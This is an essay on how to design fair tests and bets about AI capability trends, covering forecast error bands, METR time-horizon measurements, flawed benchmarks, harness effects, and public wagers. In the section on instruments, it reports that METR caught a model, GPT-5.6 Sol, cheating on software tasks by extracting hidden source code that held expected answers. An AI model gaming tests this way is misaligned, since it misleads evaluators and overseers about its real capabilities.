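Forecasts of 48 and 160 hours by spring 2027 could settle how fast time horizons are growing, because they are far apart and have a date. But Ana and Ben might still disagree about which tasks count, what software should run the models, what to do about a model that cheats, or who gets to decide.

For a test of a trend to be fair, two people who disagree about it have to settle its terms before anyone measures anything. They have to fix the claim's scope and dates, and choose a result that one of them considers much likelier than the other does. They need a measure that could prove either of them wrong, and they have to apply it to old and new systems under the same conditions. They also need a judge and a resolution rule, which states in writing how to decide whether the forecast came true. Since almost no forecast is exactly right, they have to agree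 on how large an error to allow.

### How large a miss counts

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how much error to expect from a forecast even when the trend continues. They treated the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift (the steady yearly change) and n is a random shock with a standard deviation of K. Each year starts from where the last one ended, so a shock affects the cost in every later year. Fitting a straight line through the points instead assumes that each shock lasts only a year, after which the cost returns to the line.

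Suppose a forecaster has data on m past yearly changes and looks T years ahead. Part of the error comes from the T new shocks, whose variances add up to K²T. The rest comes from the drift, which the forecaster has to estimate from only m changes. That estimate has a variance of K²/m, and a mistake in it grows in proportion to T, so it contributes K²T²/m. Together,

error variance = K² × (T + T²/m).

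If K = 0.3, a typical year ends up a factor of about 1.35 away from where the trend alone would have put it. With 12 years of data and a forecast for four years ahead, the bracket is 4 + 16/12 = 5.33, and the standard deviation is 0.3 × √5.33 = 0.69. In a normal distribution, 95% of results lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. Here that distance is 1.36, and e^1.36 is 3.9. The 95% prediction interval, where the result should fall 95% of the time if the trend holds, therefore runs from the forecast divided by 3.9 to the forecast multiplied by 3.9.

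That interval is wide. If something has doubled every year for 12 years, the forecast for the next four is a sixteenfold rise, with an interval from about fourfold to 62-fold. Someone who expected the doubling time to lengthen from one year to two would predict a fourfold rise, which is just outside the interval.

The band should be wider still. The forecaster has to estimate K from the same 12 changes, and allowing for that raises the factor from 3.9 to 4.6. Shocks in successive years also tend to go in the same direction, so they build up faster than independent shocks would. Correcting only for this, using Farmer and Lafond's estimate of the effect, gives a factor of about 5.7. Both corrections together give about seven, which would put four years of growth at half the old rate well inside the band.

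A result inside the band can still count against a trend when there is a rival forecast. Suppose Ana predicted the sixteenfold rise, Ben predicted the fourfold one, and both accept the factor of 5.7. If the rise turns out to be fourfold, it is inside Ana's band, so her trend hasn't failed by the agreed standard, but the result was about three times as probable on Ben's forecast as on hers. The band is used to judge whether a trend claim has failed, while deciding which forecaster to trust requires comparing the two probabilities.

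### Forecasting the past

Farmer and Lafond checked their formula by hindcasting, which means choosing a past date, forecasting from the data available then, and comparing the forecast with what happened. They started with 66 technologies, including transistors and milk, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Each forecast used only the five most recent yearly changes. They scored 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

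The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts. But the version with independent shocks predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones, and the data were strongly inconsistent with it. The version with persistent shocks fitted well. Farmer and Lafond had set the persistence to 0.63 to match the errors, so some of the agreement was guaranteed, though a single value fitting 20 different forecast lengths is impressive. Averaging the persistence estimated for each technology gave only 0.25. On forecasts of more than 11 years, progress was slightly slower than predicted.

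Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which technologies to leave out, so the hindcasts may be slightly easier than real forecasting. They report that their basic results depend little on which data they include.

The factor of 3.9 also applies only to a trend with the same K and amount of data as the example. K was 0.02 for milk, 0.24 for transistors and 0.83 for DNA sequencing, and technologies that improved faster were generally less predictable.

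*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used hindcasts to compare six formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles, did best. A general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, came close behind. The square root of the logarithmic error grew steadily with the length of the forecast, at a typical rate of 2.5% a year. The size of the errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

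One of the six formulas, from the economist William Nordhaus, combined Wright's law and Moore's law. It fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of their final comparison. As with the Chinchilla formula, the problem appeared only in an out-of-sample test, which uses data not used in the fit.

### When both sides expect the same result

Wright's law and Moore's law lead to different advice. If Wright is right, a government that wants cheaper solar panels should buy a lot of them, because experience in making them lowers the cost. Under Moore's law it could simply wait. Yet the hindcasts barely separate the two, and the algebra explains why. Suppose total production x grows exponentially, as e^(gt), and cost follows Wright's law, x^(−w). Then

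cost = (e^(gt))^(−w) = e^(−wgt),

which is Moore's law with a yearly rate of wg. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology they studied. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law's forecast missed, the other's usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

A better test would use a product whose output stopped growing, since more data of the same kind would not help much. Suppose output has doubled every year and cost has fallen 20% a year, which is also 20% per doubling of total production. If output then stays flat for six years, Moore's law predicts that cost will fall to 26% of its level when growth stopped. Wright's law predicts a fall to only 64%, because total production only quadruples in that time. Either result would be hard to explain under the other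 law.

Time horizons raise the same difficulty, since training compute grew steadily while horizons did.

### Who chose the start date

A trend has a start date as well as an end date, and choosing it can decide the answer. In Farmer and Lafond's method, the estimated growth rate depends on just two points:

growth rate = (last value − first value) / m,

with both values in logarithms. Everything in between cancels out. Whoever picks the start date is picking one of the two numbers that matter.

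Suppose the price of a service falls from $100 to $60 in six months, then climbs to $80 over the next seven. Over all 13 months the price fell by 20%, but over the last seven it rose by a third. In August 2026, Zhu reported a price trend that likewise changes sign between a 7-month and a 13-month window.

METR's January 2026 update is a milder example, because horizons rise whichever start date is used. The last column below gives the horizon after a year of growth at each of the newer rates, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025.

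| Models included | Doubling time on the original tasks | Doubling time on the enlarged collection | Implied best horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 92 hours |

A reading of 40 hours would be twice what the long-run trend implies but less than half of what the recent trend implies. If Ana and Ben had not named a window, she could say the result was well above the trend and he could say it was well below.

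The table also shows that a change of tasks matters most over short periods. The figure since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, while the long-run figure did not change, partly because METR had to reuse the old estimates for the three earliest models. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different range of difficulty, which it attributed to updating the collection without a rigid rule for selecting tasks.

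Forecasts based on different windows can differ widely within weeks. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, whose author works at METR, the long-run rate implied a best horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. A month after making a set of forecasts for that year, the author already thought the ones for software engineering were much too conservative.

Neither a long window nor a short one is always better. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, forecasts improved as they used more past data, up to the 16 years they tested, as one would expect if growth rates were stable. If the rate did change in 2024, including earlier years would make an estimate too low. But estimates from short windows are noisy. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the error bars for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, though the models came out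 15 months apart and the newer one was obviously better. Ana and Ben could publish all three rates, as METR did, as long as they say beforehand which one they are betting on.

### Instruments that can't show a result

A test of a trend is pointless if it would give the same result whoever was right. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom. That is three and a half doublings, or about two years of growth at METR's long-run rate. Kwa, in his note for METR, wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because the same unusual tasks affect all of them. Kwa considered the slope of the long-run trend much more important than any one model's value.

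The enlarged collection narrowed the interval, but models soon caught up with it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called it "now nearly saturated". Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR had measured human times for five of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours and estimated the rest.

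Horizon estimates can behave strangely near the edge of the task collection. In its analysis of modelling choices, METR changed every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. This lowered the model's horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. As Kwa pointed out, METR's curve can't fit short and long tasks separately. A few careless failures on very easy tasks make the whole curve shallower, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length.

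Other defensible choices move the number by similar amounts. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published lowers the same model's horizon from 12 hours to a little over 7, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning problems on which it did very well. About one in five estimated task times is also wrong by more than a factor of four. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard for a model as a typical task 4.7 times as long. METR found that most of the reasonable alternatives stayed inside the published error bars, so the bars represent the uncertainty fairly. But someone who can choose the method after seeing the results can still choose among very different estimates.

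Cheating makes the problem worse. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Under METR's standard rule, which counts a cheating attempt as a failure, the model's horizon was 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40). Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400), because several of the longest and most informative tasks then had no data. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

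Suppose Ana and Ben had bet on whether this model would reach 24 hours. Ben would win under METR's standard rule, and Ana would win under either of the other two. Agreeing on the standard rule beforehand would at least have settled the bet. But because the interval's upper limit is 40 hours, the fairest rule might have been to cancel the bet whenever the interval includes the target.

### Faulty questions

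Errors in a test can also make scores level off when the technology has not reached a limit. SWE-bench Verified, to which Kwa and colleagues applied their method, is a set of 500 real programming problems. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of those had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, so a model that solved every problem correctly could score only about 84% if the faulty tests rejected all its answers to those problems.

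The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises their scores. Because one fault lowers scores and the other raises them, nobody can tell from the total how much a model has really improved.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems from Epoch AI, had errors too. When its hardest tier of 50 problems came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in the hardest tier. By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on that tier (42 out of 43), and it later solved the last problem.

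The corrections can't explain a rise that large. Even if 42% of the original tier had been impossible to score on, a 5% score overall would mean only about 9% on the sound problems. But the corrections could easily explain a rise from 50% to 60%, so for smaller changes someone has to rerun the older models on the corrected set. According to QbitAI, Epoch AI has since declared the tier saturated. The score would now stay the same whether progress in mathematics stopped or doubled in speed.

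### The same conditions for old and new systems

The harness, the software around a model in a test, can matter as much as the model. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation scored GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, where a system must work out how to act in unfamiliar environments that people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9% on the same day with a second harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its context.

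Both results are real, but they measure different things. The higher one is closer to what a customer could get with the model and its maker's own tools. The lower one is the fair figure for a trend because the Foundation ran earlier models the same way, and the Foundation treats it as the like-for-like score. The best of those earlier models had scored about 0.5% in March, so progress was extremely fast on either harness. A forecast that some model would pass 90% by the end of the year would be right or wrong depending on the harness.

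METR ran into a smaller version of this when it replaced its in-house testing software with a widely used open-source system. It tested several models on the original tasks with both. The time horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about five and a half months later, rose from 122 to 164. Based on those two models alone, the doubling time was about 15 months with the old software and about five months with the new.

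Most of that difference may be noise. METR found a statistically significant effect of the software for o3 but not for Sonnet 4.5, and all the new values were inside the old error bars. It attributed only a small part of the overall change in its estimates to the new software. But if METR had tested o3 only with the old software and Sonnet 4.5 only with the new, the two results would have given a doubling time of about seven months, and readers could not have told how much of the growth came from the software. Running a few old models again helps guard against this problem and takes little extra work.

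### Predicting a larger training run

Scaling laws are easier to test fairly than trends over time, because a developer can decide when to collect the next data point. The developer fits the law to small training runs, writes down the loss it predicts for a larger one, and then trains the larger model.

The two made-up curves from the start of this discussion, one with a floor of 1 and one without, show how much larger that run has to be. They agree to within about 1% up to a compute of 1,000, but differ by 2% at 10,000 and by 5% at 100,000. If repeated runs of the same model vary by 1%, a test at ten times the largest fitted run would be marginal, and one at a hundred times would probably distinguish the curves. The required size depends on this noise, so someone has to measure it first.

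Engineers at Meta did this for models that recommend posts and adverts. In *Predictable Scaling*, Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether small runs could predict the effect of a design change on a full-sized model. They held out 14 changes to one model and seven to a much larger one from the fitting. They also repeated identical full-sized runs to see how much results vary by chance, and used that variation as their unit of error.

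On the smaller model, assuming that a change would have the same effect at full size gave an average error of 0.87 units, which is as good as one could reasonably expect. On the larger model, the same assumption gave errors of 2.15 and 1.75 units for two kinds of click. Fitting curves to the training data reduced those errors to about 0.7 units. The samples are small, the tests come from the company that uses the method, and these are not language models. But comparing errors with the difference between identical runs is a good way to decide how large an error must be to matter, and it requires no theory.

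Most published scaling laws are harder to check. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling, 45 of which quantified a scaling law.

| What the paper provides | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A description of how the team trained its models | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables in the equation | 36 |
| A description of how the team fitted the curve | 28 |
| The analysis code | 19 |
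| The measured scores or the saved models | 17 |

Details like these have changed the answer before. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a model ten times larger needs only about five and a half times as much text. Two years later, the Chinchilla study found that it needs about ten times as much, so developers had been training models that were too large on too little text. Later work traced most of the disagreement to differences in how the teams adjusted the learning rate (how far each training step changes the model) and other training settings, and in which parameters they counted. Researchers could find the cause only because the earlier paper had reported these details.

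Li and colleagues propose a checklist. Researchers should report the form of the equation and what its variables mean, how many models they trained and of what sizes, how they collected the results, and how they fitted the curve, including the starting values. They should also share their code. The checklist is meant to help others repeat a study, and a paper could satisfy all of it without predicting anything new. Li and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how far beyond its data a scaling law can be trusted. Anyone who publishes one should therefore say how much further they expect it to hold, and describe a training run whose result could prove them wrong.

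### A bet on pictures

Even a good test can fail if someone scores it badly. In the spring of 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could produce images in many styles but often mixed up the parts of a complicated request. Scott Alexander thought ordinary progress would soon fix this. A reader using the name Vitor thought the fix would require something close to real understanding of the world, and offered to bet on it.

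Their terms covered nearly everything in this section. Alexander wrote five prompts, including a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball and a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in its mouth. On 1 June 2025, they would use the best image generator available to make ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if at least three of the prompts each produced a picture that was right in every detail. Gwern would judge any disagreement.

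In September 2022 Alexander announced in a blog post that he had won the three-year bet in three months. He had got results from Imagen, a Google model that the public could not yet use, and judged that it had succeeded on three prompts. But Imagen was not allowed to draw people, so he had replaced the people in the prompts with robots.

Alexander substituted robots for people because of Google's policy, a reason unrelated to the result, but the substitution still changed the test. A robot holding a basketball might be easier or harder to draw than a farmer holding one, and nobody knew which. He also decided himself that the pictures were right in every detail, although the terms provided a judge for that question. Readers objected to the robots and to some of the pictures, and he withdrew the claim.

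Alexander could have avoided the trouble by asking Vitor, before generating any pictures, whether robots would be acceptable. If Vitor had agreed, the pictures would have been a fair test of the revised bet. If not, Alexander could have waited, since he had almost three years left.

The company Surge AI later tried the prompts on two newer generators, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, and reported that both failed. In July 2025 Alexander announced again that he had won, this time with OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose image generator had come out that March, before the deadline. He could now use the original prompts instead of the versions with robots.

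The bet was a fair test of what it measured, but it set a lower bar than either man's argument suggests. Suppose a generator gets 7% of its pictures right. The chance that at least one in ten is right is

1 − 0.93^10 = 0.52,

which gives it roughly an even chance of passing on three prompts out of five. A generator that gets 1% right would almost certainly fail, and one that gets 20% right would almost certainly pass. The terms could therefore show that a model had gone from almost never managing such a picture to managing it sometimes. They could not show that it was reliable, or settle whether it understood the world, which was Vitor's real point.

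A judge must also be free to publish an unwelcome answer. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on private information. Vitor and Alexander's arrangement was better in that respect, because neither of them could have stopped Gwern from ruling against him.

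The early announcement could have misled people about how quickly image generators improved, as well as about who was owed $100. Anyone who believed it would have thought that the generators took three months to learn to follow such requests. On the original terms, they may have taken as long as 33 months.

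## What should change a sceptic's mind, and a proponent's

Vitor lost his bet about how soon image generators would follow complicated requests, but he didn't have to give up his main point, because the bet didn't test it. Many arguments about AI trends go wrong in the same way. A proponent offers good evidence against a doubt that the sceptic doesn't have, then attributes the sceptic's lack of interest to stubbornness.

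### Four doubts

Someone who distrusts a forecast based on a trend may think the measure is poor, or that the trend won't last, won't carry over to other work, or won't lead to the claimed outcome. Each doubt calls for different evidence.

| Doubt | Should move the sceptic | Should not move the sceptic | Should move a proponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The measure is poor | Models do as well on new, private tasks that experts judge as a whole | A higher score on the same public test | Scores collapse on fresh versions of the same tasks |
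| The trend won't last | A result on the curve after the date by which the sceptic expected it to bend | A result so early that both sides expected it | Several results in a row below the agreed band |
| It won't carry over | Repeated measurements in another field that rise at the forecast rate | More progress in software | A horizon in the other field that doubles at half the rate |
| It won't lead to the outcome | A change in the outcome itself, such as faster growth in income per person | A passed benchmark, however hard | Years in which systems can do the work but the outcome doesn't change |

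A passed benchmark is good evidence that a trend has lasted, but very weak evidence about the consequences. Suppose two sceptics both doubt that AI will make American income per person grow by 15% in a single year. The first gives the benchmark trend a 20% chance of continuing, and such growth a 50% chance if it does. The second gives the trend a 90% chance of continuing, and such growth a 5% chance if it does. If the growth can't happen without the trend, the first sceptic starts by giving it a 10% chance and the second a 4.5% chance. If the trend then continues, the first should raise that estimate to 50%, and the second only to 5%.

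### What one good year is worth

Suppose a sceptic gives a trend a 20% chance of lasting two years, and after one year it is on course. How far the sceptic should move depends on how they expected the first year to look if the trend was going to fail. Let p be the chance that the first year looks on course if the trend will last both years, and q the chance that it looks on course if the trend will fail before the end of the second. By Bayes' rule,

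P(lasts, given a good first year) = 0.2p / (0.2p + 0.8q).

Measurements are noisy, so p is a little under 1, say 0.95. The sceptic's story about failure supplies q.

| What the sceptic expected | q | Chance of lasting after a year on course | After a year off course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth will stop late in the second year | 0.9 | 21% | 11% |
| Growth could stop in either year | 0.5 | 32% | 2.4% |
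| Growth will probably stop within months | 0.2 | 54% | 1.5% |
| Growth has already stopped | 0.05 | 83% | 1.3% |

All four sceptics started at 20% and saw the same result. The one who expected a late failure can reasonably keep nearly the same view, but the one who thought growth was already over should now expect the trend to last. People who announced in late 2024 that scaling had hit a wall, meaning that frontier progress was about to slow, belong near the bottom of the table. Few of them published a figure for q, so they could later claim to have expected a good year or two.

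The last two columns must average 20% when weighted by the probability of each kind of year, because anyone who expects their estimate to rise or fall on average should already have changed it. A sceptic who says that a good year would not change their estimate must therefore accept that a bad year would not change it either.

A good year can raise a sceptic's confidence in an old forecast without raising it in a new one. Suppose a sceptic thinks the trend has the same chance of surviving every year, and a 20% chance of surviving two years. That means about a 45% chance for each year, since 0.45 × 0.45 is about 0.2. After a good first year, the sceptic gives the original forecast a 45% chance, because only one year of it remains. But the sceptic still gives the trend a 20% chance of surviving the next two years, and will do so after every good year.

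That is consistent for a while. But if each year has a 45% chance of being good, five good years in a row have only a 1.8% chance, compared with 59% if each year has a 90% chance. The run is about 32 times as probable on the second view. A sceptic who still says 20% after such a run has failed to ask whether 45% a year was right.

By the same arithmetic, a proponent who gives a trend an 80% chance of lasting two years should drop to 29% after a first year that is clearly off course, if q is 0.5. Blaming the harness doesn't justify returning to 80% unless there was already good reason to suspect it.

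### Caplan's exams

ChatGPT got a D on an economics midterm set by Bryan Caplan at the end of 2022. Caplan wrote in *AI Bet!* that he thought at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised, and that he saw no strong reason to treat AI as an exception. He bet $500 at even odds with Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at Epoch AI. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choosing. Barnett wins if it gets an A or A-minus on at least five. Caplan marks the exams, but Barnett can appeal to another economist, who may throw out a flawed exam and replace it with an earlier one.

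GPT-4 came out about three months later and took the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. It scored 73 out of 100, an A, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he had expected perhaps a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote. He refused to concede, but put his chance of winning at 10 to 15%.

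That is a large update. Anyone who takes a bet at even odds should think they have at least a 50% chance of winning. To fall from 50% to between 10 and 15%, Caplan must have treated the result as six to nine times as probable if he was going to lose as if he was going to win. If he had started above 50%, the ratio would be higher.

Caplan still had one doubt about the measure: the exam's answers, published on his blog, might have been in the training data. Friends told him they were not. He then gave GPT-4 a midterm for a new course and reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it got the highest mark in the class. The second exam was better evidence than a higher score on the first would have been, because GPT-4 could not have memorised the answers.

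Caplan changed his mind about exams but not about the economy. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he says he expects AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. Under their bet, Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, wins $5,000 if the world's real output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Quadrupling in 20 years requires growth of about 7.2% a year, while growth of 3% a year would multiply output by only 1.8. At these stakes, Karnofsky needs only a one in six chance of winning to break even.

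Caplan recorded his mistake about exams, and his doubt about the economy doesn't depend on AI doing badly in them. Those are reasons not to accuse him of moving the goalposts, as some readers might. Before GPT-4 appeared, one reader had objected that passing exams is not an economically useful skill. It would be odd if the strength of that objection depended on whether AI passes.

### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

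Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on a much broader test on 30 December 2024. As Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out, Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. A panel that both men accept will judge. The tasks are:

- following a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- answering questions about a new novel
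- writing short biographies and obituaries without inventions
- learning almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases
- producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert
- writing Pulitzer-calibre books
- writing Oscar-calibre screenplays
- making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
- turning proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

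The terms close some loopholes. Ten separate systems, one for each task, would not count. The judges may allow about $1 million of computing power and ten weeks of one person's work per task, so AI can pass a task that no company has attempted. After a mathematician raised concerns, the two narrowed the proof task to 20 papers that rely on results already in a computer library, and AI has to convert all 20.

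AI can fail only two tasks, so Marcus would win if it failed at the books, the screenplays and the discoveries, even if it did the other seven tasks perfectly. The bet may therefore depend on what the panel understands by "Pulitzer-calibre".

Brundage risks $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, both payable to charity, so he should have taken the bet only if he thought his chance of winning was above 91%. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* together gave him a 17% chance. If AI falls short, the forecasters will have thought that result about nine times as probable as Brundage did. If it does eight tasks, he will have thought that result about five times as probable as they did. Someone should therefore learn a good deal from either result. With nearly 15 months left, no ruling has been announced.

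Marcus has also challenged much bolder forecasts. Elon Musk guessed in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025. Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that he publicly rejected the forecast, and that the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the bet to $10 million. No such system had appeared by the end of 2025, which is strong evidence against Musk's date but hardly any evidence against a slower trend.

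### A pessimist's predictions from March 2025

In *A Bear Case* (2025), Thane Ruthenis predicted with about 80% confidence that language models would become useful tools but would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can. He believed in scaling laws but thought they measured the wrong thing, and he expected the case for other views to disappear by the end of 2025.

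| Prediction in March 2025 | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI would probably beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | Too early: OpenAI reported about 40% on the easier tiers that December, and the hardest tier fell in September 2026 |
| GPT-5 would improve less on GPT-4.5 than GPT-4.5 had on GPT-4 | Unclear, because he named no measure and expected GPT-5 to be a bundle of existing models |
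| More training would let agents handle only slightly longer tasks | Wrong on METR's tasks, where the best horizon rose about twelvefold in a year |
| Reinforcement learning would not spread far beyond work that is easy to check | Unclear, because few tests separate it from other improvements |
| Language models would still be tools in the 2030s | Too early to judge |

The result for long tasks is the most informative, because Ruthenis and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, had agreed in the comments that it mattered most. Kokotajlo expected companies to keep training their models on longer problems, perhaps doubling the length every six months. Ruthenis predicted that this would "somehow not work" beyond a certain level of complexity.

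A twelvefold rise in a year fits Kokotajlo's view much better than Ruthenis's. It doesn't refute Ruthenis, because he had objected before the rise that METR's tasks are unrealistically tidy, so the objection isn't an excuse made up afterwards. But he should still change his mind somewhat, since he had also written that software agents break down once a program becomes complex enough, and longer software tasks at least partly test that.

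He also wrote that if AI solved mathematics, he would not know what to expect, and the rest of his predictions might fail. When a reader later described how much newer models had helped with proofs, he added that he would become concerned if models rapidly improved at producing new ideas on their own. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, and warned that results nobody had yet put into a computer-checkable form could contain errors. The manuscripts are much closer to the evidence he asked for than another exam score would be, though they fall short of solving mathematics. If checking confirms the main results, he should lower his 80% considerably.

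### Sceptics on the EA Forum

Sceptics on the EA Forum, a discussion site about effective altruism, have combined several of the four doubts. One argued that models still made elementary mistakes, such as treating an event in 2025 as the cause of one in 2024. This writer saw only moderate, gradual progress from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and then to o3-mini, and surveys of experts gave much later dates for AGI than AI companies did. Another argument was that a high score on an IQ test proves little, since a model may have memorised similar questions, and that people should look at economically valuable work instead.

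Some of these arguments have held up better than others. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress has continued at roughly the same pace or faster since then, so it may be fair to call it "gradual" but not "slowing". Examples of silly mistakes soon lose their value as evidence, because the next model may not make them. The demand that models do economically valuable work has held up best. To make it a test, the sceptic would have to name the work, the success rate and the date.

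*My AI Predictions for 2027*, another sceptic's reply to *AI 2027*, does give a date, but some of its predictions are too easy to satisfy. It predicts that models in 2027 will make mistakes that no five-year-old would. Just one would confirm this, even if such mistakes were rare. Its forecast that the market for AI companions will at least double is much easier to check, but a doubling would be weak evidence about the models' intelligence.

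Some sceptics have changed their minds. In 2023 Jessica Taylor predicted that AI in 2025 might solve a particular word puzzle but would probably fail at some similar puzzle that people find easy. In *2025 in AI predictions*, she marked this false and said she had underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models. Because the prediction allowed for any similar puzzle, she could have defended it indefinitely, but she chose not to.

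### Bets on the outcome

Doubts about AI's consequences should be tested against a measure of those consequences, such as the one in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that, by the end of 2033, American real GDP per person would have grown by at least 15% within a year. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it would not. These odds imply a 20% chance of such growth.

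The terms use growth in income per person, not benchmark scores. The growth must be measured from the previous peak, at least a year earlier, so a recovery from a slump doesn't count. If income per person fell by 10%, it would have to rise by 28% from the bottom to pass. The population count includes only people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. If the first estimate falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the government's third estimate.

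American income per person usually grows by about 2% a year, so a 15% rise normally takes seven years. Meeting the 15% threshold would therefore be very strong evidence of an extraordinary change, though the terms don't require anyone to show that AI caused it. Missing it would be weaker evidence against such a change, because MacAskill would lose even if growth were 10% a year, which would also be extraordinary. Ordinary growth in 2027 shouldn't change either side's mind much, because people who expect an explosion in the early 2030s also expect an ordinary 2027.

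Something other than AI can decide a bet about AI's effect on jobs. The writer Freddie deBoer made a bet that he wins only if several conditions all hold. One is that no official American occupational category loses half its jobs by 14 February 2029. Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, pointed out that a tiny category might halve for its own reasons. The government lists about 800 detailed occupations. If each had a 0.1% chance of halving without any help from AI, and the chances were independent, there would be a 55% chance of at least one halving. Setting this problem aside, Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning, but thought that many or all of his conditions would fail within six to eight years, so deBoer could win the bet and still be wrong about AI.

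A bet can also fail to separate the two views. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) used revenue thresholds that run to the end of 2026. One threshold is a quarter in which Nvidia earns less than $8.5 billion from data centres. In the quarter to July 2026 it earned $89 billion. Remmelt gave himself about a 25% chance of winning and Marcus gave him 4%. Remmelt therefore put the chance of no crash at about 75% and Marcus put it at 96%, a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. Both men also expected AI to develop more gradually than forecasts of AGI in 2027 suggest, so the absence of a crash can't settle whether those forecasts are right.

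### When AI speeds up AI research

Many forecasts of very fast progress assume that AI will accelerate its own development. In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, Anthropic set a threshold for this acceleration at an AI that could fit two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and estimated that it had grown about 35-fold a year. Two years of progress would therefore be a 35², or roughly thousandfold, increase.

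A test should define its baseline as carefully as its threshold. Ord cites an estimate that effective compute grows about twelvefold a year, which would compound to only 144-fold over two years. A sceptic and a proponent who agree that "progress must double" could still differ by a factor of eight over what that means.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even if the figure is right, it measures how much of the work AI leads, not how fast the research goes. If the 26% took no time and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to cut the time taken by half the work to zero.

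Ramez Naam took the sceptical side the same month in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, reading the results on OpenAI's own research tasks as flat. A steep rise on those tasks would count against his reading. A doubled pace of progress at the frontier would be stronger evidence against the sceptical view, provided that AI's contribution was clear. It would need to be clear because progress on Epoch AI's index had already sped up by about 90% in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, when AI was doing very little of the research by itself.

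### Forecasts that were too slow and too fast

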